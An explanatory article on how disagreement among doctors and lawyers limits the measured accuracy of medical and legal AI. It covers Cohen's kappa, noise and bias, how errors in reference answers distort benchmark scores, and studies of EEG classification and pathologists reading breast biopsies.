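# Expert disagreement in medicine and law as a limit on measured AI accuracy

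## What the claim says and how expert agreement is measured

Doctors who look at the same scan or patient record often reach different conclusions, and so do lawyers who read the same judgment. This matters for artificial intelligence because researchers usually test medical and legal AI systems by comparing their answers with an expert's. The expert's answer, called the reference answer, may differ from the correct answer, where there is one. This rarely happens in school arithmetic, but it can happen in a diagnosis, and some researchers conclude from this that an AI system's performance cannot exceed the level of agreement among the experts behind its reference answers.

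Researchers compare AI systems by scoring them on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. The score is usually the share of the system's answers that match the reference answers, but for free-text answers a human or machine grader awards points instead. Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its answers a number, called the reward, and adjusting the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks a sum, a second model or a person's judgment, and any mistake in it affects what the model learns.

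### The three parts of the claim

The idea that expert disagreement holds AI back in medicine and law combines three claims, that it limits AI's scores, its learning and its pace of progress. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

The claim is that expert disagreement caps the score a model can get. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, a study of how physicians grade chatbot answers, write that disagreement "sets a structural ceiling on performance". Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, express the idea mathematically by treating a doctor's answer as the flip of a biased coin. Suppose the reference answer on each item is whatever most doctors chose, and another doctor picks it with a probability equal to the share who chose it. If that share is 60% on every item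 of a 100-item test, the other doctor can expect a score of 60 and has about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of reaching 80. If the share is 90%, the chance of reaching 80 is 99%. Items on which opinion splits evenly cannot distinguish an expert from a guesser. If two doctors disagree about whether a disease is present, for example, a coin flip always matches one of them.

However, the calculation describes a typical doctor, and a model may not make the same errors. The actual ceiling is the highest score a perfectly accurate model could get against a given set of reference answers. It depends on how often those answers are wrong, which is not the same as how often experts disagree. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, cites work from 2022 that warns against treating agreement as a hard ceiling for machine learning.

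A cap on what a model can learn would be more serious than a cap on its measured accuracy, since better scoring would not remove it. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, list what earlier experiments found when training data contained wrong labels: lower accuracy, more complicated models, a need for more training examples, and more difficulty identifying the relevant measurements. Most of these make training harder but do not necessarily limit what a model can learn. Developers can collect more examples, for instance, and this helps at least while the experts' errors are scattered. If the experts all make the same error, more of their labels only reinforce it. A model's score can also misrepresent what it has learned. A model that reads scans better than the doctors who taught it may lose marks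 for doing so, and another may score perfectly because it has learned the doctors' shared mistakes.

Another claim is that disagreement explains why measured results in medicine and law improve more slowly than in mathematics and coding. The usual support for this claim comes from reinforcement learning. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method has worked especially well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, and that many open-ended medical questions can't be checked as easily. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives the example of Sudoku, where anyone who knows the rules can verify a grid that took an expert hours to solve. Competition mathematics has unique answers, and code either passes its tests or fails them, but only a limited set of tasks can be checked this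 way.

Lacking a ready way to check answers is a different obstacle from expert disagreement. Even if every pharmacist agreed on a safe combination of drugs for a particular patient, a developer would still have to pay a pharmacist to confirm that a model's long reply contained that answer. Zhu and colleagues point to answers that are partly correct or incomplete, and to the cost of having physicians write rubrics (lists of criteria by which an answer earns or loses points) for every question. Both difficulties can arise even when doctors agree. The boundary between fields where answers can be readily checked and those where they can't may also shift. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reviews earlier work in which a single reward model was used to supervise training in medicine, chemistry, psychology and economics, although unreliable checking remained an open problem. The claim about progress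 therefore needs evidence that the fields progress at different rates and that disagreement, rather than cost or scarce data, explains the difference.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

All of this depends on how much experts agree, which is commonly measured in two ways. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two experts, judging separately, give the same answer. It is easy to understand but makes experts look more reliable than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time.

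Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement rate and P<sub>e</sub> the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>).

The top of the fraction is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement, and a negative value means that the experts agree less often than guessers would. (A relative, Fleiss' kappa, handles more than two experts.)

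In the invented figures below, two doctors, A and B, each examine the same 100 patients for one disease. The disease is common in one clinic and rare in the other.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors find it | 40 | 5 |
| Only doctor A finds it | 10 | 10 |
| Only doctor B finds it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither doctor finds it | 40 | 75 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
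| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the clinic with the common disease, each doctor diagnoses it in 50 of 100 patients. If they assigned the same number of diagnoses at random, both would say yes for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of patients and no for another 25%, so they would agree on 50% by chance. They agreed on 80%, which is 30 points above chance out of a possible 50, or 30/50 = 0.60.

Where the disease is rare, each doctor finds it in 15 patients. The agreement expected by chance is now 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% on yes and 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% on no, or 74.5% in total. The doctors still agree on 80 patients, but that is only 5.5 points above chance out of a possible 25.5, so kappa falls to 0.22. When nearly everyone is healthy, two doctors who mostly say "healthy" will agree on most patients whether or not they can recognise the disease.

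*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows with real data that kappa can be low even when experts usually agree. Two veterinary eye specialists examined 60 dogs and judged from each eye whether the dog was fit to breed. For the left eyes, they agreed on 53 of the 60 dogs (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because both approved nearly every dog. When the researchers rearranged the data so that approvals and rejections were about equally common, keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

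Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to cases where one outcome is very common or an evaluator strongly favours one answer. Some statisticians blame the measure. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* criticises kappa for giving no credit for agreement that comes from expertise. For example, two doctors may call most patients healthy because they correctly see that most are. Kappa calculates chance agreement as if raters always guessed, which doctors do not.

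That is fair, but the low kappa is also informative. In the rare-disease clinic, the two doctors found the disease in 25 patients between them and agreed on only 5. For the dogs, a separate measure of agreement was 94% for approvals and 22% for rejections. Kappa is therefore more useful than the 88% for judging agreement about sick patients or unfit dogs, while the agreement rate is the first figure to check when estimating how many marks a model might lose on a benchmark that counts matching answers. The labels often attached to kappa help little, since a value of 0.18 is "slight" on one published scale and "poor" on two others, and Kowalska and colleagues consider the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

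Neither number measures correctness. James distinguishes reliability, how consistently people apply a scheme, from validity, whether they are measuring the right thing. Biased or oversimplified instructions can produce high agreement. Two doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook may have a kappa close to 1 even when both are wrong.

### What stands behind the reference answer

How much an agreement figure matters depends on where the reference answer comes from. In the simplest case, one expert supplies it, as when a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and writes "pneumonia". This doesn't show how contested the case is. As Elangovan and colleagues point out, when there is only one opinion, the share of doctors who hold it is unknown and should not be taken as 100%.

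A panel provides more information than a single expert. Five radiologists might look at the X-ray and vote three to two for pneumonia, or two might disagree and a third settle it, which is one form of adjudication. Benchmarks often record the result only as "pneumonia", omitting the disagreement. Elangovan and colleagues treat the adjudicator's verdict as one more opinion, since another adjudicator might have decided differently. This seems right when the adjudicator sees only what the first two saw. It is less convincing when the doctors discuss the case, because one may point out a shadow that another missed.

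A confirmed outcome rests on more than opinion. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient will survive the night, the outcome will be known by morning. A tissue result or a court's ruling can also serve as a confirmed outcome, though both involve human judgment.

Finally, experts may vote on a question that has no factual answer. If seven of ten lawyers prefer the tone of one letter to a bereaved client over another, their vote produces a reference answer without establishing a fact. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between predictive judgments, which aim at a true value, and evaluative judgments, such as the sentence for a crime, which have no true value to aim at. It also notes cases in between. Whether a patient would have done better on the other treatment is a factual question, but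 nobody can observe the same patient on both, so a vote may be the only reference answer available.

Sylolypavan and colleagues compared several of these sources. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and adrenaline dose. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from another dataset, in which the patient either left intensive care alive or died there within the hour. The average kappa between the models' grades was 0.255, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Models based on majority votes were consistently worse than the best available. The consensus of only those consultants whose grades a model could learn to reproduce gave better results in most cases.

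The study is small, with 60 training records, few of them graded E. A grade of illness is also not a forecast, since many patients graded E on arrival in intensive care do not die within the hour. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that a majority vote neutrally summarizes what the experts know.

### Why experts differ

Experts may give different answers because one of them slipped. A tired doctor overlooks a line in the record and would change the answer on a second look. Or the record lacks something: two doctors who do not know whether the patient smokes fill the gap with different assumptions, and would agree if someone told them. Or the question has no single right answer, as when two competent lawyers weigh a client's money against the client's peace of mind. (Sylolypavan and colleagues also list insufficient expertise, which matters less when all the judges are specialists.)

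The remedy depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them makes a slip, extra opinions tend to correct it. If information is missing, the experts need a fuller record, because without one a larger panel only measures how people guess. If the question has no single right answer, a larger panel gives a better estimate of how opinion divides but doesn't get closer to a correct answer. Borgohain and Mariathas draw a related distinction for medical conversations, between uncertainty that more context would remove and genuine medical ambiguity, and find that only the first is associated with more disagreement among physicians.

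In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, an error that judges share, from noise, the scatter among their judgments. Five shooters are biased if their shots all land low and to the left, and noisy if their shots land all over the target. Measures of agreement detect noise but not bias.

They illustrate the kinds of noise with two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. If one judge's sentences are longer on average, the difference is level noise. If the judges would rank the ten offenders differently, because one is harsher on repeat offenders and the other on those who hurt vulnerable victims, that is pattern noise. If a judge would give a different sentence for the same case on another day, when tired or in a hurry, that is occasion noise. In the definitions that Dlugos and colleagues take from the book, occasion noise is the temporary part of pattern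 noise, and the lasting part is called stable pattern noise.

In the invented clinics, doctors A and B find the disease in exactly the same number of patients, so there is no level noise between them. Their disagreement about 20 patients is all pattern noise, lasting or passing. By contrast, one dog examiner rejected two left eyes and the other seven, and six of their seven disputes went the same way. This suggests that the second examiner is stricter, though with so few disputes it could be luck.

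"Noise" is a loaded word for expert disagreement. Kahneman and Sibony define it as unwanted variability. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who reach different diagnoses, at least one of whom must be wrong. That is true of diagnosis, except when a patient has two diseases. Sentencing has no true value, and the objection to variability there is that it is unfair for a sentence to depend on which judge the defendant happened to get. Sibony and Sunstein acknowledge that pattern noise also reflects people's values and tastes. Counting all of it as error assumes that the question had one right answer.

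To distinguish passing lapses from settled differences of view, researchers need data in which the same expert judges the same case twice without recognising it. Few datasets include such repeat judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas found that level noise, the variation in overall strictness between physicians, was small in their data. But no physician had graded the same case twice, so they could not say how much of the remaining disagreement would have recurred if the same physicians had graded the cases again a week later.

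## Whether a model can score higher than experts agree

Many researchers have treated the rate at which experts agree as the highest score a model can reach. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, made this their main hypothesis: "the inter-annotator agreement approximates an upper bound for a classifier performance". The annotators were 83 people who sorted 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages into negative, neutral and positive, and the classifiers were models that did the same. Annotators labeled about 15% of the tweets twice, so the researchers could measure how well people agreed with each other and how well a model agreed with people on the same scale, Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa.

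The Polish tweets fit the hypothesis well. The classifier improved until it had been trained on about 150,000 tweets, where it reached 0.536, and then levelled off just below the annotators' 0.571. Mozetič and colleagues concluded that labelling more tweets is not worthwhile once a classifier gets that close.

Other tweets fit the hypothesis less well. The Bulgarian classifier scored 0.378, above the annotators' 0.367, and a classifier for tweets about the stock market slightly exceeded its annotators' 0.438. The researchers responded that agreement below about 0.4 is a poor guide to how hard a task is, and that too few of the stock-market tweets had two labels for a reliable estimate. Both points are reasonable, but they also exclude the cases that count against the hypothesis. A plateau can also result from the classifiers' limited input. These classifiers used only standard features of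 the text, and the researchers expected a major leap from adding context, such as who wrote a tweet and how people reacted to it.

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for the origin of the idea that agreement between human annotators limits machine performance. They found six papers on language processing that stated it outright, none of which cited a source. The six statements do not all make the same claim. One treats agreement as an upper bound on "the accuracy of any classifier", while Resnik and Lin write that it limits "our ability to measure automated performance". Resnik and Lin's claim is easier to defend, because unreliable reference answers can hide a difference between two systems without making either of them worse.

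Boguslav and Cohen then asked a literature search service for counterexamples. The search narrowed about 100 papers to six, which described 20 systems that had scored above the agreement between annotators. Some of the systems found medical terms in clinical notes, and another detected lies in trial recordings, a task at which people do only slightly better than chance. The median agreement for the 20 was 0.75 and the median score was 0.836. These results don't show how often systems exceed annotator agreement, because the search selected papers in which this happened. Some of the margins may also come from comparing different measures. Unlike kappa, the usual score for such systems does not correct for chance. This matters little when chance agreement is near zero, as in marking names in a text, but more when there are only a few categories. Even so, the exceptions mean that agreement is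 not a strict upper bound, and arithmetic explains why they occur.

### The arithmetic for a yes-or-no question

If two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. When each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 81% + 1% = 82% of questions. A perfect model matches either doctor whenever that doctor is right, so it scores 90%, which is 8 points above the agreement rate. If the reference answer is the majority vote of three such doctors, the perfect model scores 97.2%, because the vote is right that often.

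| Each doctor is right | Two doctors agree | Ceiling, one doctor as reference | Ceiling, majority of three as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97.2% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 84.4% |

Real models are not perfect. Let a be the share of questions that a model truly gets right, and r the share on which the reference answer is right. The model earns a mark when both are right, or when both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Its measured score is therefore

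a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r) = (2r − 1) × a + (1 − r).

Setting a to 1 gives the highest possible score, which is r. Setting a to p gives the rate at which two doctors agree, because scoring a second doctor against the first is like scoring a model that is as accurate as a doctor. Under these assumptions, a model scores above the agreement rate if it is more accurate than the doctors and below it if it is less accurate.

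When reference answers contain errors, the benchmark shows a model's true improvement multiplied by 2r − 1. If r is 0.75, the factor is 0.5, so a model that improves from 80% to 90% true accuracy moves only from 65% to 70% on the benchmark. A researcher then needs roughly four times as many questions to detect the improvement with the same confidence as with error-free reference answers. At r = 0.9 the same improvement appears as eight points, and at r = 0.5 it doesn't appear at all.

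Results on chest X-rays are similar. Elangovan and colleagues compared doctors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, on 500 X-rays, grouped by the share of doctors who backed the majority answer. In judging whether part of a lung had collapsed, the doctors were 31 points more accurate than the model where they were unanimous, 20 points where 80% agreed and 8 points where 60% agreed. If the share of doctors stands in for r, the formula predicts from the unanimous gap that the other two should be 19 and 6 points. For an enlarged heart, the gap was 46 points on unanimous cases. The formula predicts gaps of 28 and 9 points for the other two groups, and the measured gaps were 26 and 10. The predictions are close, but X-rays that divide doctors may also be less clear, which could narrow the gap for a different reason.

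### Where the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that every doctor reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, but the other 20 are so blurred that each doctor is in effect guessing. Each doctor is still right 90% of the time. Two doctors now agree on all the clear scans and half the blurred ones, or 90% overall, and a perfect model also matches either doctor on 90%. The agreement rate therefore equals the ceiling, as Mozetič and colleagues supposed. Using the majority vote of three doctors would not help, because their vote on the blurred scans would still be a guess. We can therefore infer little about the ceiling from an agreement rate without knowing whether the disagreements are scattered or concentrated on a few hard items.

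The calculation also assumes two possible answers. A rare disease diagnosis can be wrong in hundreds of ways, so a wrong model will seldom choose the same wrong disease as a wrong reference answer. If the two never chose the same wrong disease, the score would be a × r, and at r = 0.75 a ten-point gain in accuracy would raise the score by 7.5 points instead of 5.

The assumption most likely to mislead is that the model and the experts make their mistakes independently. Suppose a group of radiologists all mistake a certain harmless shadow for a tumour, and the shadow appears on 10 of 100 scans. Their reference answers are right on the other 90, so a perfect model scores 90. A model that has learned this error from the radiologists makes the same 10 mistakes and scores 100, higher than the perfect model. If its 10 mistakes were independent of theirs, it would score 82 on average, and if they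 all fell on scans the radiologists read correctly, it would score 80. A model with a true accuracy of 90% can therefore score anywhere from 80 to 100.

*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that errors shared by a test and an imperfect reference can raise or lower measured performance. Statistical methods can estimate each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreements alone. These methods depend on assumptions about how the errors are related, and some overstate accuracy when those assumptions are wrong.

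A study's result can depend on which reference labels it uses. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people without specialist training labelled medical images with and without help from AI. When the researchers scored the decisions against the dataset's original labels, AI help produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. When they scored the same decisions against the consensus of independent radiologists, the gain was small and no longer significant. A gain that shrinks in this way could arise if the AI and the original labels had mistakes in common, because people who followed the AI's advice would then be marked correct for repeating them.

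Comparing a model with a panel's consensus can also make the model look better than the experts. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) reports that experts often differ from each other more than AI models differ from the experts' consensus, and concludes that models can be more consistent than human experts. Some of that difference would appear even if the model were no more accurate than the experts. In the example with doctors who are right 90% of the time, two doctors agree on 82% of questions, but a model that is also right 90% of the time matches the majority of three doctors on about 88%, because the vote removes some of the individual doctors' mistakes. A fairer test compares the model with a doctor who did not take part in the vote, whose expected score is also about 88%.

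### Simulated annotators

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, built artificial annotators whose behaviour they could control, to find out when a model scores above the agreement between its annotators. Each item was a single random number. The higher the number, the more likely an annotator was to answer yes, but the answer still depended on chance. Two annotators each labelled a different half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on the 1,000 labels and ran the whole procedure 100 times.

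F1 combines the share of a model's yes answers that match the reference with the share of the reference's yes answers that the model finds. The best possible score is 1. The two annotators averaged 0.58 against each other, and the model scored 0.67 against them. Kappa was 0.16 for the annotators and about 0.35 for the model.

When annotators' answers vary by chance, a model can match them more often than they match each other by always giving the most common answer. Suppose each annotator independently has a 70% chance of saying yes to an item. Two annotators will agree 58% of the time (0.49 for two yeses and 0.09 for two noes), but a model that always says yes will match either of them 70% of the time. The most common answer always matches a randomly chosen annotator at least as often as two annotators match each other, and the two rates are equal only if the annotators are unanimous or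 evenly split.

The model predicted the annotators' answers better than they predicted each other's, but it did not get closer to the truth, because these items have no correct answer. Whether its higher score means better medicine depends on whether the most common answer among doctors is also the right one, which the simulation does not test.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied how differently the two annotators set their threshold for saying yes, how consistently each applied it, how much information the annotators had that the model lacked, and whether the model's answers were partly random. They ran each of the 54 resulting combinations 400 times.

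The model did better relative to its teachers when they applied different standards. If one radiologist calls a lump suspicious from 6 millimetres and another from 10, a model that learns from both may settle on about 8. It then disagrees with each of them over a range of 2 millimetres, while they disagree with each other over a range of 4. If 6 millimetres is the medically correct threshold, the model is still wrong about lumps of 7. Models that learn from doctors' conflicting readings of retinal photographs face the same problem.

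The model lost to the annotators in 8 of the 54 combinations, and in all 8 the annotators used a second piece of information that the model never received. In medicine, the annotator could be a doctor who has examined the patient, while the model sees only the scan. Missing information was usually not enough on its own to make the model lose, since in 7 of the 8 combinations its answers also varied by chance. In the eighth, the missing information mattered most and both annotators applied the same standard very consistently. Experts like that can agree closely because they share knowledge that the data leave out, which makes their agreement rate hard for a model trained on those data to reach.

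The researchers chose settings in which they expected the model to win and others in which they expected it to lose, so its 46 wins out of 54 do not show how often real models beat their annotators. In the combination they considered realistic, the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different standards, and the model won despite lacking a little information. The simulated model was also the right kind for the simulated task, except where they deliberately withheld information. They suspect that language models in earlier decades fell short of human agreement because the models were too crude for the task, and that researchers mistook this shortfall for a limit.

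### Brain recordings and the wrong agreement figure

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp, and a neurologist may report the recording as normal or abnormal. By 2020 several models had reached about 86% accuracy on a public set of recordings from Temple University Hospital. Gemein and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology*, suggested that this was close to the best possible, because published studies had found that neurologists agreed on 86% to 88% of recordings. *Scope and Arbitration in Machine Learning Clinical EEG Classification* (2023) points out that those studies each relied on only two neurologists, and that a broader study later found 82% to 86% agreement.

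Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024) then reported 99.0% accuracy on the same set in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*. Earlier models had cut each recording into short windows, judged each window separately and averaged the results. This works badly when a recording is abnormal because of one brief event, since most of its windows look normal. The new system added a second model that learned how to combine the judgments. It made two or three errors per run on the 276 test recordings, always among the same three recordings, and a specialist who reviewed those three found the evidence partly ambiguous.

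The result refutes the 86% limit, but it does not show a model scoring above the agreement of the people behind the labels. The hospital's documentation gives an agreement of 97% to 100% for this set, as Gemein and colleagues noted at the time. Its curators also chose recordings for how well they suited the task. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues describe a panel that reached a consensus on the labels, while *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (2025) describes software that extracted them from neurologists' reports and students who checked them. On either account, the 86% to 88% came from other doctors reading other recordings, so it was never the right figure for this set. A model can also learn to reproduce the judgment of one person or team, even if another team would have judged differently.

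The same researchers tested their method on 26,504 recordings from the hospital's full archive, using labels that software had extracted from the clinical reports of many neurologists. The best system reached about 87% accuracy, which they describe as close to the limit set by expert agreement, given published agreement rates of 82% to 88%. The arithmetic above suggests more room for improvement. If two neurologists agree on 82% to 88% of recordings and make independent mistakes, each is right on about 90% to 94%, which is the highest score a model could get when measured against one neurologist's report. A measured 87% would then correspond to a true accuracy of roughly 92% to 96%. These figures depend on the assumption of independent mistakes. If the disagreements came mostly from ambiguous recordings, 87% could be near the limit. Each recording has only one report, so these data can't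 be used to tell which explanation is right.

### Estimating the ceiling from real labels

Because a score against expert opinion is hard to interpret, Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, recommend that researchers use words such as "accuracy" only when they compare a model with a reference standard, meaning the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. Otherwise, they should report "agreement" with a comparative method.

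Suppose that one panel of doctors answers a set of yes-or-no questions and a second, equally good panel reproduces 70% of its answers. If the panels and the model all make mistakes independently, each panel is right about 82% of the time. A perfect model would then score 82% against the first panel, and a ten-point gain in a model's true accuracy would raise its score by about six points. A model that scores 75% would have a true accuracy of about 90%. If the mistakes may not be independent, but the panel is still right 82% of the time, that model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 93%. It would therefore be a mistake to report the 75% as accuracy rather than as agreement with the panel.

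Reporting two limits instead of one also helps. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both for ratings by people. The lower limit is how closely a typical person matches the average of the other raters, and a model that reaches it has matched human performance. The upper limit is the score of an ideal model free of the random variation that affects individual raters. A model between the two does better than a typical rater but can still improve, which a single figure for "human agreement" does not show.

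The upper limit is difficult to estimate with few raters. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied short texts that people had labelled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 labels each. If the reference is one annotator chosen at random, a model does best by giving each text its most popular label, so the highest possible score is the average share of people who choose that label. Three people give a poor estimate of that share. If the wider population splits 80 to 20 on a text, three people will all choose the same label about half the time, and it will look as if nobody disagrees. This makes the limit seem higher than it is. Careless labels make it seem lower, since they look like real differences of opinion.

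Inoshita applied several statistical corrections to a model that gave the wrong emotion on about 39% of the texts. Depending on the method, the estimated share of those errors that no model could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%. The same labels and answers could therefore suggest that the model had plenty left to learn or that it had already reached the limit. A share above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a sign of an error in the estimate, such as an accuracy limit set too low, rather than as evidence of superhuman ability. The only claim that held under every method was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

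Emotions differ from diagnoses because many of these texts may have no correct answer beyond what people say. But a medical benchmark with two or three opinions per case has the same shortage of labels, and anyone who claims that a model has reached the limit has to account for it. More opinions make estimates of the limit steadier. For another set of texts, with about eight or nine labels each, the estimates spanned about 5 percentage points, compared with 10 for the texts with 3.4 labels.

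## Breast biopsies read by pathologists

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope. When a scan suggests breast cancer, the tissue result usually determines the diagnosis, so researchers often treat it as the correct answer when they test other methods. But the result is a pathologist's interpretation, and two pathologists may interpret the same tissue differently.

Pathologists sort breast biopsies into four broad categories. Benign tissue contains neither cancer nor abnormal cells that raise the risk of it. Atypia means the tissue contains such cells but no cancer. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), cancerous cells fill a milk duct but have not spread beyond it. In invasive carcinoma, they have spread into the surrounding tissue. The category helps determine whether a woman has surgery.

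### An expert panel and 115 pathologists

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, compared the diagnoses of practising US pathologists with those of an expert panel. The researchers selected 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont and used one slide from each. They included more atypia and DCIS than a pathologist would normally see, to measure disagreement about those categories precisely.

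Three well-known breast pathologists read all 240 slides separately and gave the same diagnosis on 180 of them (75%). They settled the other 60 by discussion, which sometimes gave a better answer than a vote would have. On one slide that showed mostly DCIS, two of the three had missed a tiny area of invasion. A majority vote would have recorded DCIS, but the panel confirmed at its meeting that the cancer was invasive.

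The 115 pathologists, from eight states, then read 60 slides each, with 27 to 30 of them reading each slide. They knew each woman's age and biopsy type and had unlimited time, but they could not get a second opinion or order further tests. The researchers gave them no category definitions and asked them to diagnose as they would at work. Of their 6,900 diagnoses, 75.3% matched the panel's.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Slides | Panel members' first readings that matched it | Pathologists' readings that matched it | Pathologists' readings that were milder | Pathologists' readings that were more severe |
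|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 72 | 91% | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 72 | 80% | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| DCIS | 73 | 97% | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 23 | 97% | 96% | 4% | – |
| All slides | 240 | 90% | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Most of the disagreement was over the 72 atypia slides. Pathologists read them 2,070 times and diagnosed atypia in 990 readings, benign tissue in 719, DCIS in 353 and invasive carcinoma in 8. On one slide, 13 of 27 pathologists chose atypia, 9 chose benign and 5 chose DCIS.

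On slides the panel diagnosed as atypia, the pathologists gave a milder diagnosis twice as often as a more severe one. Of the panel members' own first readings, however, 12% were more severe than the final diagnosis and 8% were milder. Practising pathologists may therefore need stronger evidence than these experts before they diagnose atypia, which would be a systematic difference rather than random variation. Elmore and colleagues found that the disagreement was spread widely across pathologists and slides, rather than concentrated in a few of either. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five.

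Borgohain and Mariathas cite the 75.3% and the 48% as examples of widespread disagreement among doctors, but neither figure is a ceiling on a model's measured accuracy. Elmore and colleagues also tried replacing the panel's final answer with the participants' most common one on the 17 slides where the two differed and the panel members had initially disagreed. This barely changed the results. A model that reproduced the panel's answers exactly would score 223 out of 240, or 93%, against this alternative reference. It could lose more marks if the panel and the participants shared mistakes, but switching references lowers its score by only 7 percentage points.

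For atypia alone, the ceiling is probably lower. If each of the three panel members is right on 80% of these slides and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote would be right on about 90%, which sets the ceiling. This figure is rough, partly because the 80% was measured against final answers that each member helped to write. It is still far above the 48% that a typical pathologist achieved.

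Agreement also depends on which slides the pathologists read. According to CLP Magazine's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, the study upset pathologists because it seemed to suggest that nearly 25% of their readings might be wrong. That rate applies to a set weighted towards difficult slides. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reported that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses after the results were adjusted to the mix of biopsies in the US population. The apparent limit on AI accuracy would therefore be much lower on a benchmark of hard slides than on one of ordinary slides, even with the same doctors and panel.

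The adjustment makes agreement on atypia look worse. When a pathologist diagnosed atypia, the panel would have chosen a milder category in 53.6% of cases and a more severe one in 8.6%, so it would have confirmed about 38%. Benign tissue is much more common than atypia, so misreading even a small share of benign slides as atypia can produce more false diagnoses than correct ones.

### The same pathologist, months later

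In a second phase of the research, 49 pathologists read the same 60 slides again at least nine months later, and the researchers compared each person's two sets of answers. Repeat readings are needed to distinguish momentary lapses from lasting differences of opinion.

| Category | Same pathologist, two readings | Two different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
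| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 92% | 89% |

For atypia, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 53% of the time (95% interval 47% to 59%). They therefore disagreed with themselves on 47% of these readings, and they disagreed with each other on 57%. The ratio of these rates suggests that about four-fifths of the disagreement between two pathologists (roughly 70% to 90%, given the interval) would appear even if the same person did both readings. This part is occasion noise, and lasting differences in strictness or training can account for only the rest.

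Occasion noise need not mean carelessness. Atypical ductal hyperplasia, the common form of atypia in the milk ducts, has the same kind of cells in the same arrangement as low-grade DCIS. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, explain that pathologists distinguish the two by size, at about 2 millimetres or two duct spaces. A careful pathologist could measure a lesion near that limit twice and reach two different diagnoses. They also describe the milder lesions and low-grade DCIS as a biological continuum, so the boundary is partly a convention.

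A single pathologist's reading is a poor reference answer for atypia, because a pathologist who labelled a benchmark and took the same test nine months later would score about 53% on those cases against their own labels. Repeated readings would average out lapses but would not settle the diagnosis of a borderline lesion.

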